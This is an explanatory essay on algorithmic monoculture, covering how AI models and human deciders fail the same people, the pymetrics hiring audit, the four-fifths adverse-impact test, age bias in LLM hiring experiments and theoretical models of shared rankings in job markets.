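Chen also shows that comparing models two at a time, the usual method, cannot reveal how often all of them fail. In the benefits example, suppose three officers each wrongly refuse 10,000 claimants, and any two share exactly 1,000 refusals, as independence predicts. All three may have refused the same 1,000 people, or each pair may share a different 1,000, so that nobody is refused by all three. An auditor who checked only pairs would call the officers independent in both cases, although independence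 predicts 100 systemic failures. For the mathematics problems, a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2.1% of questions, well under half the observed rate. Because all the models failed together on only 17 questions, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it grew as Chen added models.

A panel of models can also be worth much less than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was worth 2.2 independent voters, according to a formula that discounts votes for their average correlation.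 Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, but this estimate comes from pooled answers, not from tracking individual annotators. The panel included older models, such as GPT-4o.

Choosing models from different families is the obvious remedy, but it does less than buyers might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models that judged whether claims were true. They use a standard formula for how often two deciders are both wrong:

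*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. For two benefits models with 6% error each, the formula gives 360 claimants whom both refuse if the errors are uncorrelated, and about 2,390 at a correlation of 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower that to about 1,830.

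Those two correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs within a family and pairs from different families, using one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. With that method, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for cross-family pairs. With another method, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A partner from another family may make less similar errors but more of them, which can cancel the benefit. Error rates also varied so much that some pairs shared almost no errors, while in others both models accepted more than a quarter of the false claims. An agency looking for a second opinion would do better to measure joint errors on its own cases than to choose a model by its vendor.

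Models that work together can end up even more alike. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model review and revise each other's work over several rounds. On software-writing tasks, the reviews reduced the total number of security flaws but made certain flaws more common, so the remaining errors were more concentrated. Mixing models from different developers did not prevent this.

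### Shared defects or hard cases?

In all of these comparisons with independence, as with the complicated benefit claims, deciders may fail together only because some cases are hard. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores difficulty. Their one-third baseline also assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects that assumption because models favour certain answer positions, and it uses a baseline that preserves each model's answering tendencies. Under that stricter test, one comparison, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets a separate baseline for each question, based on how often other models' wrong answers to it match.

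Toups and colleagues knew about the objection but still chose independence as their baseline. They argue that difficulty has no neutral measure, so a baseline that allowed for difficulty would have to specify for whom. They add that someone who fails everywhere suffers the same consequences whatever the reason.

Toups and colleagues also tested how much of the overlap in failures could be explained by some cases being harder than others. In one of the photograph sets, ten people had labelled each face, and the systems failed together more often on faces the labellers disagreed about. But joint failures exceeded the baseline even on faces the labellers agreed about. The second test, the dermatology comparison, gave more support to the hard-cases explanation. The third test calculated how unequal the cases would have to be for difficulty alone to produce the overlap. Typically, about a quarter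 of them would have to be around 3.5 times as error-prone as the average, which the researchers regard as extreme.

Kohli reached a similar conclusion using disagreement among the human annotators as a measure of difficulty. If the nine models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate, but it was 72% accurate. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of that shortfall, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale. However, annotator disagreement measures what people find hard, and different items may be hard for models.

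*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) instead estimated question difficulty from the models' own results. It used data from the same two leaderboards as the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on. Once the analysis allowed some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

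A second experiment complicates this apparent retraction. The researchers trained 57 models to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and would be expected to make similar errors. On their own, the forests seemed independent, because the analysis counted any question they all got wrong as hard. Their shared errors became visible when the researchers added other kinds of model, which got some of those questions right. If all the available models share a weakness, this method will wrongly count the questions they all get wrong because of it as hard.

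Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern. In the benefits example, an analyst could declare 6,000 claims impossible to decide correctly and the other 94,000 impossible to get wrong. The model that repeats itself would then appear perfectly independent across its three decisions, even though it had refused the same 6,000 people every time. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand, on theoretical grounds, what a baseline may explain away, and to report results for several reasonable baselines. They find that the Helm data are not enough to tell whether its models share defects. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, the models clustered by who had built them rather than by which subjects they were good at, which is evidence of real monoculture.

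Independence is a sensible baseline for counting how many people every model fails, but it can't show that the models are to blame. An agency thinking of replacing its officers needs to know how those officers would have decided the claims that the model gets wrong. It could take a sample of wrongly refused claims and have several officers decide each one separately. If the officers refuse most of them too, the claims are hard and the model has done these claimants little harm. If the officers refuse only one in ten, as in the benefits example, an officer would have paid nine in ten of the people the model wrongly refused.

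## What happens when employers share a hiring model?

Unlike most of the systems compared so far, which answered test questions or sorted photographs, hiring tools affect people's livelihoods. Many employers buy their screening tools from the same few suppliers. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

Vendors rarely let outsiders see what their tools do across many employers, but pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4,197,168 applications. About 3.4 million people submitted them between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, the company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from their paper, but it could not change or block their findings.

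### From computer games to a rejection

Pymetrics assesses applicants through 12 or 16 short online games rather than their résumés. It designed the games to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 players who already do that job for the employer from random players in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The employer sees "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it.

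On average the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. A recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter, who may still turn it down.

Most employers therefore have their own model, trained on their own staff. They share the vendor's method and, most importantly, the applicant's results. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a player's results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once carries those results into every application to a pymetrics client during that time.

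Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used. An applicant whom one of these models rejected at one employer was certain to be rejected at any other employer using the same model. But very few applicants were screened by the same model at two employers, so the study is mainly about different models that one vendor built in the same way.

### The four-fifths test

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has long used a rule of thumb to detect adverse impact. A hiring procedure fails if it selects members of one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Failing can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

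The researchers checked for chance with a standard formula:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is their combined selection rate. A gap counts if *z* is at least 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 58% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72. With 300 white and 30 Black applicants, *z* is about 1.7 and the position passes. With ten times as many applicants in each group, *z* is about 5.3 and it fails. The test can therefore miss a large disparity in a position that few people apply for.

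Testing hundreds of positions also risks false alarms, because some will fail by luck. Bommasani and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among failing positions to 5%. They could test only positions with enough applicants who had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
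|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have failed for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. Adverse impact could also be more widespread than the table shows, because 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, which left many positions with too few people to test. Adverse impact by sex was much less common, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one.

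### Why the totals look fair

When all positions are pooled, pymetrics passes the four-fifths test, because the overall rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants. Researchers at pymetrics had published a pooled analysis that also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. The company's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment for Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

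Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 70% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white applicants for the warehouse job, and 35% and 55% for the finance job. Each group's overall rate is 52.5%, so the tool looks fair when the two jobs are combined, even though a Black applicant for the finance job is less than two-thirds as likely to be recommended as a white applicant.

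In the actual data, dilution probably mattered more than this kind of cancelling out, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. In the 82 positions that failed the adverse impact test for Black applicants, the models' recommendation rate for Black applicants was about 29 percentage points lower than for the most-selected group. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to these positions. Averaged over all their applications, the shortfall is about 7 points, too small to fail the test.

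If the models had recommended every group in the failing positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. The Asian figure is higher because Asian people submitted about five times as many applications.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the test shouldn't be applied to pooled data, because federal guidelines assess hiring one job at a time. Even pooling within an occupation hid most of the disparities. For computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just high enough to pass, but 8 of the 48 positions failed. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, yet the worked example in its guidance appears to merge data from different employers and positions.

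An audit of the benefits model could go wrong in the same way. The model pays 40% of the group of 5,000 and about 97% of other claimants, a ratio of 0.41, so the test would catch the problem if the auditor compared those two groups. But suppose the 5,000 belong to an ethnic minority of 25,000, and the other 20,000 are paid at the same rate as the majority. An auditor who compared only ethnic groups would find that the model pays about 85% of the minority and about 97% of the majority. The ratio would be 0.88, and the model would pass.

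The test is also lenient when a procedure accepts nearly everybody, because it compares acceptance rates rather than refusal rates. The benefits model could refuse 22% of the group, about seven times the rate for everyone else, and still pass.

The test's legal standing is now in doubt, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic of pooling. In June 2026, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make employers liable for unequal effects whether or not they likely intended them, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The EEOC then sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda listed January 2027 as the date for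 the rescission to take effect, though other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

### Where the disparities might come from

The models never saw an applicant's name, race or sex. Pymetrics also tries to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for seven models. When Smith (2026) interviewed the researchers for *Q&A* about what might have gone wrong, Sarah Bana guessed that behaviour in the games stands in for race. One game measures willingness to take risks by having players pop balloons, and a person living in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana also pointed out that the models learn from an employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

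Bana said the study contains no causal evidence, but Stanford HAI wrote in an article that these tools "increase racial bias". The researchers couldn't show an increase because they didn't know how recruiters would have treated the same applicants without the tool. They note that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions in their experiment. That is lower than 10.6%, but it comes from a different test on different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show whether pymetrics was worse than the recruiters it replaced.

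### Rejected for every position

Adverse impact concerns groups, so to look for repeated rejection of the same individuals, Bommasani and colleagues counted the people whom the models rejected for every position they applied for. This happened to 10% of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions and 4% of the 522 who applied for ten.

Both rates are higher than they would be if positions rejected applicants independently. As a rough baseline, if every position independently rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and about one in 6,000 who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten. In the Kline data, by contrast, employers' decisions matched the baseline for independent decisions.

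Some of this excess may reflect who applies repeatedly. A person who gets a job usually stops looking, so people with ten applications may include many whom earlier models rejected. People also tend to apply for similar jobs, and models for similar jobs are likely to give high scores to similar play.

Bommasani and colleagues could get around part of this problem, because a model, unlike a recruiter, can judge any number of extra applicants. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%.

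Few people would apply for 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they took the models that had actually assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with any of those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then simulated applications by drawing models at random from each person's set. The share of people rejected every time fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

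The search is much harder for some people than that average suggests. If the person with 52 recommendations applied for ten positions chosen at random from all 495, they would have about a one-in-three chance of being rejected for all ten. With 25 applications, the chance of being rejected for all of them would still be about 6%. Nobody in the sample was in the position of Creel and Hellman's Juan, whom every employer's program would reject for years. Even the least successful applicants could get a recommendation, but they would need many more applications than other people.

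*Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*, a blog post by the recruiter placementist, accepts the findings on individual positions but objects to how commentators have used the rest. It points out that the study covers one game-based tool and that 84% of applicants applied for a single position. The numbers support this criticism, since four per cent of 522 is about 21 people, out of more than three million.

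However, the records include only applications that went through pymetrics. Someone who appears in them once may have applied for 30 other jobs that used different tools or none, so the data cannot show whether many or few people were shut out of work.

### Rejections are not errors

Nobody measured how suitable the applicants were, or whether the people pymetrics recommended became better employees. The figures on systemic rejection therefore cannot show how many rejections were mistakes.

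The missing information about applicants' merit makes the finding of systemic rejection harder to interpret. The finding of adverse impact stands without it because adverse impact is a difference in selection rates, though a court might still accept that difference if the selection method served a real business need.

Bana told Smith that employers should ideally let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. This would supply the missing evidence by showing how many of the people an employer's model rejects would have succeeded, and whether such mistakes are more common in some groups than in others.

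### Ten language models and two applicants

Another way to deal with merit is to hold it constant. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had language models choose which of two invented applicants to interview for a job vacancy. Each profile listed a job title, a degree, a school and some skills, all drawn from real employment data. One applicant's profile stayed the same, while the other's had eight versions. These differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or white person and a man or woman, and in whether the graduation date implied an age under 35 or over 45. If a model chose one version more often than another, only the name or the date could explain it.

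They repeated this for 760 pairs of applicants in 76 occupations. They showed a model every version 20 times, reversing the order of the two applicants in half the trials to cancel out any preference for the first or second. The model's *callback rate* for a version was the share of the 20 trials in which it chose that applicant.

The ten models came from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral. Bone and colleagues tested each one at two stages. A *base model* has only learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Companies normally use post-trained models. Comparing the two stages can show at which stage shared biases enter.

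After post-training, all ten models chose older applicants less often than younger ones, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. This gap was on average 3.6 points larger than in the base models, and it grew in eight of the ten. The models tended to favour Black applicants and women, but post-training had no consistent effect on either preference. An employer could therefore reduce age bias by changing models, but none of these ten would eliminate it.

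The developer of one model, Olmo, had published versions from several stages of post-training. The age penalty rose from 5 to 10 points when the model learned from example answers, and later stages barely changed it. That stage also most improved how well the model matched applicants' skills to vacancies, so developers may not be able to simply skip it.

### Shared bias or shared judgement?

Two models can reject the same people because they share a prejudice or because they agree about who is better qualified. Bone and colleagues distinguish these causes by measuring each model's bias separately from its rating of the profile. Suppose a model picks a profile in 14 of 20 trials when it belongs to a young white man, but in 10 of 20 when it belongs to an older white man. Its callback rate falls from 70% to 50%, so its bias against the older version is 20 percentage points. Its rating of the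 profile itself is its average callback rate across all eight versions.

The researchers then compared every pair of models on each part. *Bias correlation* measures how closely two models agree on which versions of a profile they favour. *Residual correlation* measures how closely they agree on which profiles they rate highly, after averaging the scores of each profile's eight versions. Post-training raised the average bias correlation by 0.092 and the average residual correlation by 0.377. Most of the new agreement was therefore about the profiles, not about race, sex or age.

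Bone and colleagues think this agreement probably reflects better judgement of applicants' qualifications. They measured how closely each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. These matches explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates before post-training and 16.5% after, while race, sex and age explained about 1.5% both times.

That is weak support for their interpretation. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and match quality is measured only by similarity of wording. Averaging over the eight versions removes the effects of names and dates, but keeps any other quirk the models share. If ten models overrated the same university, for example, their agreement about its graduates would count as residual correlation, so residual correlation can include shared mistakes as well as shared good judgement.

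### Who gets left out

Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded if that person's callback rate is below 50% with at least nine of the ten models. This happened to 5.6% of applicants with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Since each choice has one winner and one loser, some exclusion is unavoidable when models agree. About half of the applicants would be excluded if all ten models always agreed, and about 1% if each model's choices were effectively random.

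Exclusion rates for the eight combinations of race, sex and age ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% after post-training. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made inequality worse. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups widened from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but it narrowed in relative terms. The worst-treated group was nearly three times as likely to be excluded as the best-treated one before post-training and less than twice as likely afterward.

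Age accounted for most of the remaining differences. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The same profiles appeared in every version, so differences in qualifications cannot explain this gap. Excluding older applicants at the same rate as younger ones would have been fairer, but it would have lowered the overall rate only from 17.3% to 14.5%.

These rates depend heavily on how an employer uses the models. When Bone and colleagues had them rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, older applicants again fared worse, and post-training again increased the age penalty. But exclusion rates for the eight groups ranged from 47% to 55% after post-training, compared with less than 1% before. The experiment is better evidence that these models share an age bias than of how many people they would exclude in practice.

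The test also differed from real hiring. The profiles were much shorter than ordinary résumés, and every model received the same instructions, whereas employers would write their own. A graduation date can also suggest more than age. If two people have the same job title but one graduated 25 years earlier, a model may treat the older person's career as stalled. The researchers chose models that fit on a single processor, with between 14 and 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger commercial models might show a different bias or agree with one another more.

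## Does a shared model shut out more people, or different people?

In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, far more applicants got no interview when every firm used the same language model than when the firms used a variety of models. But that doesn't necessarily mean fewer people would be hired. If 30 firms have one post each and fill them all, 30 people find work whichever models the firms use. A shared model might therefore change who goes without a job but not how many people do. This is the central point in Hedden and Raghavan's case against the worry about exclusion.

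### Counting jobs instead of rejections

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same model, though people often assume otherwise, because the competition changes as firms hire. If firms choose in turn from the same ranking, the first takes the top candidate and rejects the runner-up. The second firm then hires the runner-up, because the top candidate has left the pool.

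They consider three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C comes last in two of the six possible orders, so C has a one-in-three chance of not being hired.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is left jobless if Firm 1 picks A and Firm 2 prefers B to C, or if Firm 1 picks B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. Each case accounts for six pairs, because Firm 1 makes that pick in two of its six orders and Firm 2 has that preference in three of its six. C is therefore jobless in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again one in three.

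Separate rankings leave C unhired in 12 of the 36 pairs. They look safer than that because both firms put C last in only four. In one of the other eight, Firm 1's order is A, C, B and Firm 2's is B, C, A, so both firms rank C second and neither hires C.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that people who expect separate models to shut out fewer applicants are assuming a fixed pass mark, which implicitly adds jobs. Suppose scores are pure luck, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and ten firms together have jobs for half of the applicants. If the firms share one score, a pass mark of 50 fills the jobs. If each firm draws its own score and keeps the same pass mark, all but about one applicant in a thousand will pass somewhere, far more than the firms can hire. To hire only half, they have to raise the pass mark to about 93. Peng and Garg (2023) prove in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that the pass mark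 is always higher with separate scores in their model of a large job market with a fixed number of places.

The number of people hired stays the same only if firms fill their posts. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that see the same scores and can interview only a few people. If ten firms each interview only the top scorer, at most one makes a hire. Firms can avoid this by anticipating whom their rivals will interview, for example by interviewing the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skipping the second. When there are many firms with few interviews each, this leads to almost as many hires as a central planner could achieve. But firms need to know how many rivals are interviewing each person, which is hard to learn from their own records. Unless the hiring platform tells them, a shared model could leave more posts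 empty and more people out of work.

Researchers also disagree about whether getting past the first screening matters in itself. The philosopher Kathleen Creel holds that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan say this is like claiming that a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. They accept that an interview can bring practice and confidence, but think it is usually worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. The pymetrics data can't show how much difference getting past the screening made, because Bommasani and colleagues saw the models' recommendations but not the employers' final hires.

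### Could a whole group go without?

A group's share of the jobless can grow even if their total number stays the same. If 100 people compete for 50 jobs, 50 will be left without work however the jobs are assigned. If ten of the 100 belong to a minority, a fair draw would leave about five of them jobless. A shared model that ranks all ten at the bottom would leave all ten jobless, and about five more jobs would go to people outside the group.

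For someone who knows nothing about the models, sharing one doesn't make it more likely that a given group will be shut out entirely. It might seem to, because one model seems more likely to be biased against a group than dozens of models are. Hedden and Raghavan test this with 100 candidates and 90 firms that hire one person each. If the firms share a ranking, a group of ten goes entirely without jobs only if its members fill the bottom ten places. If the firms have 90 different rankings, the group can miss out in many other ways, just as C did when both firms ranked C second. Without knowledge of the models, any ten people are equally likely to be the jobless ones under either arrangement.

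Which arrangement is more likely to shut out a whole group depends on what we know about the models. If every available model ranks some group last, a shared model is certain to shut out a whole group, while separate models might rank different groups last and leave someone from each with a job. If no model does this, a shared model can't shut out a whole group, but separate models still could through an unlucky combination of choices. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither arrangement is generally safer, but add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all the outcomes follow from a single ranking.

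These arguments are about groups that lose every member, which is a very demanding test. Under the benefits model, 40% of the worst-served group are still paid, so the model excludes no group by this test. When the harm is less extreme, it matters more whether different deciders' biases offset one another. In the experiment with fictitious applications, employers' biases offset one another for sex but apparently not for race. Older applicants would likewise gain little from a change of model if every available model marked them down, as all ten did in Bone and colleagues' test. Peng and Garg say that their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread or worsen such biases.

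### Better for each firm, worse for both

When the number of jobs is fixed, a hiring mistake changes who gets them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each gain by adopting a more accurate shared model, yet together hire weaker candidates than they would have without it.

For example, suppose two firms each want to hire one person. Ann would be worth 3 to either firm, Ben 1 and Cara 0. Each firm has a recruiter who ranks them correctly 80% of the time and otherwise puts Ann last, which moves Ben to the top. The firms could instead share a model that makes the same mistake only 8% of the time. The firm that hires first is chosen at random. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

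| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Firm uses the shared model | 2.10 | 1.88 |

A firm does better with the model, whatever its rival does. But when both adopt it, each gets 1.88, down from 1.94 when both used recruiters. Two independent recruiters overlook Ann, the best candidate, only if both make the mistake, which happens 4% of the time. With the shared model, a single mistake makes both firms overlook her, which happens 8% of the time. One candidate goes without a job in every case, but sharing the model doubles the chance that it is Ann.

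Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate model that has this effect, provided two conditions hold:

- **Preference for the first position:** When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is still better on average than the second choice in that ranking. This makes an independent opinion valuable to the firm that hires second.
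- **Preference for weaker competition:** A firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The proof begins with a model that is only as accurate as a recruiter. If a firm's rival uses that model, the firm will prefer its own recruiter because the recruiter's opinion is independent. If the model were almost perfect, the firm would use it even though its rival did too. At some accuracy in between, the firm must be indifferent between the model and the recruiter.

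At that level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the model does equally well with the model or a recruiter. But a firm with a recruiter does better if its rival also uses a recruiter, because the competition is weaker. Both firms are therefore better off with recruiters than with the shared model. If the model is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but the two together still hire worse people than they would with recruiters.

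In the example, a firm is indifferent when the model is right about 91% of the time. Above 96%, the shared model overlooks Ann less often than two recruiters do, so the harm disappears.

The losses from sharing a model are small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples. In one case with three candidates, the firms' combined result is about 4% worse. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

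Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if firms freely choose their sources of advice, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement, however many firms there are. This guarantee assumes that every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A model that regularly ranks strong members of one group below weaker candidates from outside it violates this assumption. The guarantee weakens as such bias grows, and disappears if the bias can be arbitrarily large.

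### Many firms and many opinions

The advantage of separate opinions can be much larger when there are many firms. In Peng and Garg's model, each applicant has a true value, and firms see only that value plus a random error. If firms share a score, the same error affects the applicant's result at every firm. If each firm has its own score, an applicant finds a job as long as at least one score clears the pass mark.

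Suppose Alice is a stronger candidate than Bob, but Bob has a 25% chance of outscoring her at any one firm. Over many firms, both will get some lucky scores, but Alice's highest score will almost certainly be higher than Bob's. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of independent firms grows, the chance of finding a job approaches 100% for applicants good enough to deserve one of the places and zero for everyone else. This holds even if no firm is accurate and firms share no information. If all the firms use the same score, adding more firms doesn't correct its errors.

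This result requires very large errors to be rare. If they are common enough, a weak applicant's luckiest score is a poor guide to merit, and hiring becomes nearly random. The result also requires independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible for people as well as models. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A candidate whose accent puts off every manager will not get a fair score by applying to more of them.

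Kim and colleagues tested the predictions on a subset of 30 real résumés that they had rated by hand, with 15 firms hiring one person each. Among the markets that used language models, the best-rated applicants were least likely to find jobs when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. But firms did best with the newest model from each AI company, not with the most varied selection. The newest models made more similar errors, but in this test their greater accuracy outweighed that.

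Successful applicants do better under a shared model, as they did in Kim and colleagues' simulation. In Peng and Garg's model, they all get their first choice because anyone who clears the shared pass mark has an offer from every firm. With separate scores, many have to settle for whichever firm rated them highly. Hedden and Raghavan add that several offers might help a candidate negotiate higher pay, although most research on this concerns people who already have jobs.

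A shared model makes some strong applicants more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to get no job, so whether they prefer it will depend on how much they fear unemployment.

A shared model also removes the advantage of sending many applications, because each one gets the same score. With separate scores, each application is another chance of a lucky result, which favours people with the time and money to apply widely. Among US students using the Common App, an application form accepted by many colleges, those who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

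### When there is no fixed number of places

All these counting arguments depend on scarcity. If one applicant misses out on a job, another gets it. Hedden and Raghavan extend the argument to college places and, as an approximation, to loans, since lenders have limited money. They accept that it fails for film awards, because nothing stops every jury from honouring the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

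The number of correct diagnoses is not fixed, so when a model misses one patient's tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis in exchange, even if treatment is scarce. A patient who seeks a second opinion needs only one of the two doctors to be right, so two doctors who miss the same tumours leave more people undiagnosed than two who miss different ones. The same is true of speech recognition for anyone who can switch products. When all three commercial systems in the earlier comparison mistranscribed the same recording, no one else's speech was transcribed correctly as a result.

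Hiring can combine both situations. Any number of applicants could pass pymetrics' screening, but the employers had a limited number of jobs. A shared error can therefore increase the number of people who never reach a recruiter without increasing the number who end up jobless.

The benefits example has no quota at any stage. All 100,000 claimants are entitled to the money, so correcting one mistake takes nothing from the others. If the agency had only 90,000 grants, 10,000 people would go without one however it decided, and a successful appeal would take a grant from someone else.

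If everyone who is wrongly refused asks for a second decision, independent officers reduce the number left without money from 10,000 to 1,000. The model refuses the same 6,000 people again, so it leaves 5,000 more people without money than the officers do, although it wrongly refused 4,000 fewer at first. In the group of 5,000 for whom the model works badly, 3,000 people are still without money, compared with 50 under the officers.

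This reversal depends on people appealing and on the second officer judging independently of the first. If fewer than about 44% of refused claimants appeal, the model still leaves fewer people unpaid. If everyone appeals, the officers keep their advantage unless the second officer repeats at least 60% of the first one's mistakes. In the earlier example with complicated claims, the second officer repeated only about a third of them.

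Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the harm of a shared model in hiring, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals overlook. Benefit claimants lack this protection because they can apply to only one agency, and no rival gains by noticing that they qualify.

### The same people, year after year?

Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people keep missing out. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long-term unemployment can use up people's savings, damage their health and reduce their chances of future interviews. Ten people who are each jobless for one year may therefore suffer less in total than one person who is jobless for ten years.

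Hedden and Raghavan consider a market in which every job lasts a year and everyone then applies again. If a shared ranking never changes, the same people miss out every year. Separate rankings allow some turnover even when they stay fixed, because the order in which firms hire can affect who gets a job. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, then B is jobless when Firm 1 chooses first, and C is jobless when Firm 2 does.

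But they argue that any decent model will take account of recent work and new qualifications, so its ranking will change. When a shared ranking puts different people at the bottom, different people must go without jobs. With separate rankings, the same person can miss out again even if the rankings change. Suppose two firms each hire one person. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and hires A, while Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A and hires C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Firm 1 hires C and Firm 2 hires A, so B misses out both times.

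Hedden and Raghavan also point out that combining many independent opinions makes hiring more accurate, and accurate results tend to be stable. If the best candidates stay the same from year to year, separate models may select them more consistently than one error-prone shared model would. Employment could then be more unequal over time with separate models.

These replies show that a shared model need not exclude the same people every year, but they are less reassuring about people it excludes by mistake. Ann should have been hired first, so her case differs from that of a weak candidate who keeps losing to stronger ones. If the recruiters make fresh mistakes each year, Ann has a 0.16% chance of being jobless two years running. If they share a model that also makes fresh mistakes each year, her chance is 0.64%. But if the model's mistake comes from something lasting about Ann, her chance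 is 8%, and it stays at 8% over longer periods.

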